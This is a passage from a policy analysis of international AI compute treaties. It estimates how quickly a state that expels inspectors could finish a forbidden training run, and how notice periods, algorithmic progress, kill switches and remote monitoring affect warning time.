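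Knowledge of the sites lasts longest because the evidence is visible from outside. The chip count goes out of date as fast as new chips are delivered. Knowledge of what the chips are running goes out of date almost immediately, because inspectors can't infer today's training run from yesterday's. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that checks made without the host's cooperation can reveal the broad scale of a country's computing but are of limited use for judging particular computations.

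The last chip count would at least let analysts calculate how much computing the host could have done since. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a week, 6.3 × 10²⁶ in six months and 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years. If the number of chips doubled every year, the two-year total would be about 5.5 × 10²⁷. A cautious government might plan for the whole amount, even if the host had used the chips to run chatbots.

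Inspectors returning to a data center would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can measure uranium again. A finished model is a file, and the chips that trained it look the same afterward. The host's records could narrow down what might have happened while the inspectors were away, but they would need a reason to trust those records.

Methods that depend on people would decline more gradually. Interviews would stop when inspectors were expelled, but an engineer could still report a secret project, and Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to people who do. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence gathering may work without the host's cooperation, but its findings are difficult for third parties to check. Because the United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons, other governments might want more than a secret assessment before agreeing to sanctions.

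### How long a forbidden training run would take

The warning time depends mainly on how many chips the host has when the inspectors leave. The length of a training run in days is

days = C ÷ (N × s × u × 86,400)

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed the developer achieves. For a run of 10²⁷ operations at 40% use, the formula gives these results:

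| Number of chips | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | 145 days | 72 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 14 days | 7 days |

The first speed is for an H100 calculating with 16-bit numbers. The same chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, the format Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates. The last column is an assumption about a newer chip.

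The shortest notice period in the treaties compared earlier was 90 days. A million chips would finish the run well within that time, even if they were the slowest ones. With 100,000 of the slowest chips, the run would take longer than the six months' notice that Open Skies requires, but less than the 12 months that Scher and colleagues propose. The same number of the fastest chips would finish in less than 90 days. A government that started training on the day it gave notice could therefore have its model before it legally left the treaty. A government that suspended the treaty, as Russia did with New START, might not give any advance notice.

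To make the notice period useful, the draft treaty requires a departing country to remove its large clusters or disable them under supervision. A government leaving to train a bigger model would have little reason to comply.

The other side also needs time to notice a violation and decide how to respond. The draft treaty gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If analysts needed two weeks to conclude that a million-chip site was training, and then waited five days for an answer, they would have ten of the 29 days left. With the fastest chips, the run would be over before they reached their conclusion.

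The treaty's Executive Council might not act in that time either. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, including on whether to approve challenge inspections. As written, this rule appears to let either country block an inspection of itself, which no single state can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The time to respond depends on how far the limit is below the point where a model becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where that point is. A strict limit does not lengthen the warning time by itself. At the speed in the first column, 100,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about seven hours.

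### When better algorithms overtake a limit

That distance shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁶ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two. For 100,000 of the slowest chips, the 290 days would fall to about 96 and then 32, with no added chips. A limit set at one-hundredth of the dangerous level would lose that margin in a little over four years.

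Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations by a factor of about seven. Daley adds that some models perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover. He therefore considers training compute a useful warning sign for now, but not a lasting measure of what a model can do.

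*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop their most advanced AI work but keep adding chips. As the chips accumulate, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other side has less time to respond. In the model, cooperation lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In one calibration, the agreement holds until month 25.5 if both countries also do matching, verified safety research, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. On these estimates, a regime could weaken within about two or three years even if nobody broke the rules, though the exact months depend on the model's assumptions.

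One answer is to lower the limit regularly. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. This is faster than amending most treaties, but either government could still block a permanent change, just as any party could block changes to the limits on conventional forces in Europe.

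Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. They argue that otherwise home computers could eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centers would not be enough. But a research ban is harder to verify than a count of chips. Verifying it means watching and interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Most of that would stop when inspectors left, and satellites could not detect any progress researchers then made.

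*How to Catch a GPU* notes that an agreement can define its threshold as a total number of operations or as processing speed. Checking a total requires a record of use. A speed limit would be easier to check from outside because it restricts how much equipment may work together, which satellites and supplier records can help estimate even after inspectors are expelled. But a speed limit would need to be lowered regularly as algorithms improved, and it would restrict companies that wanted the chips for harmless purposes.

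### Designs for a loss of access

Some instruments could at least make an interruption obvious immediately, so analysts would not lose days finding out that monitoring had stopped. In the low-trust design, the other country would notice missing fingerprints, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters that could be checked remotely for tampering.

The difficulty is telling a fault from cheating. In the working draft's example, a cosmic ray changes a single bit and a fingerprint fails to match. If governments treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if they get used to excusing mismatches, the instruments will no longer deter cheating. The draft proposes extensive testing to learn how often faults occur, then an agreed series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of error or intent, but it leaves the details open. Data center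 inspectors would also need a backup for broken instruments, as inspectors at Votkinsk had in their right to have missile canisters opened.

Automatic rules could reduce the time governments spend arguing about what to do. The draft treaty's rule that unverifiable chips must be off would also make some violations easier to detect, an advantage Scher and colleagues do not discuss. Analysts cannot reliably tell training from ordinary use from outside a data center, but heat and power use give them a much better chance of telling whether a very large site is running at all. A host that expelled inspectors and left the chips on would be visibly breaking the rule. But the rule would not itself turn the chips off, and the treaty's preferred way of confirming that they are off is to have inspectors in the building.

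Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft does not adopt. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or they could use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license. Either would work even if the host stopped cooperating. But China summoned Nvidia over the possibility of such a switch, and armed forces would hardly depend on computers that a rival could turn off in a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. That would make abuse less likely, but if the host were one of those parties, it could protect itself by withholding approval.

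As a last resort, the draft treaty would allow members to sabotage or bomb data centers to stop the development of superintelligence, and would ask the other members not to retaliate. The strikes on Iran are a poor precedent, because they ended inspections of the enrichment plants and left the uranium unaccounted for. Models would be even harder to account for, since copies could survive the destruction of the chips that trained them.

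Smaller steps make it easier for the countries to return to the agreement. Daley suggests starting with closer inspection or the suspension of mutual market access. The host could also withdraw access in stages, for example by sending foreign inspectors home but leaving the network devices running, so that the other country kept receiving fingerprints. That country would learn almost nothing from them at first, but if relations improved, inspectors could use them to audit the months they had missed. This would avoid part of the problem with the camera recordings that Iran kept, because the other country would already have the fingerprints. The host would still have to save the traffic, and the fingerprints would be less trustworthy because the low-trust design relies on guards and cameras to protect its devices.

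Reversible steps do not guarantee that a rival will return to inspections. The American countermeasures under New START, for example, did not bring Russia back. Such steps are most useful when the rival knows what consequences each step carries and how to get it lifted, as with the penalty that persuaded China to admit American audit inspectors.

The parties could also agree in advance on a minimum set of information that would stay available without further consent: satellite images, supplier records, a public database and the last agreed list of sites and chips. Bans on concealment and on interference with satellites would support this, but they would not stop a government that had decided to break the agreement openly. The information could not show what the chips were running, but it would help the other side estimate how much time it had to respond.

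Physical limits could add to that time. If a site had only slow cables, which are adequate for running finished models, its owner would have to rebuild the network before starting a large training run. Keeping chips in a few large data centers would also help, because satellites can watch those more easily than hundreds of small ones. Scher and colleagues see another benefit in that concentrated chips are easier to disable. But a government that has seen Iran's declared enrichment plants bombed would have a reason to refuse to concentrate its chips.
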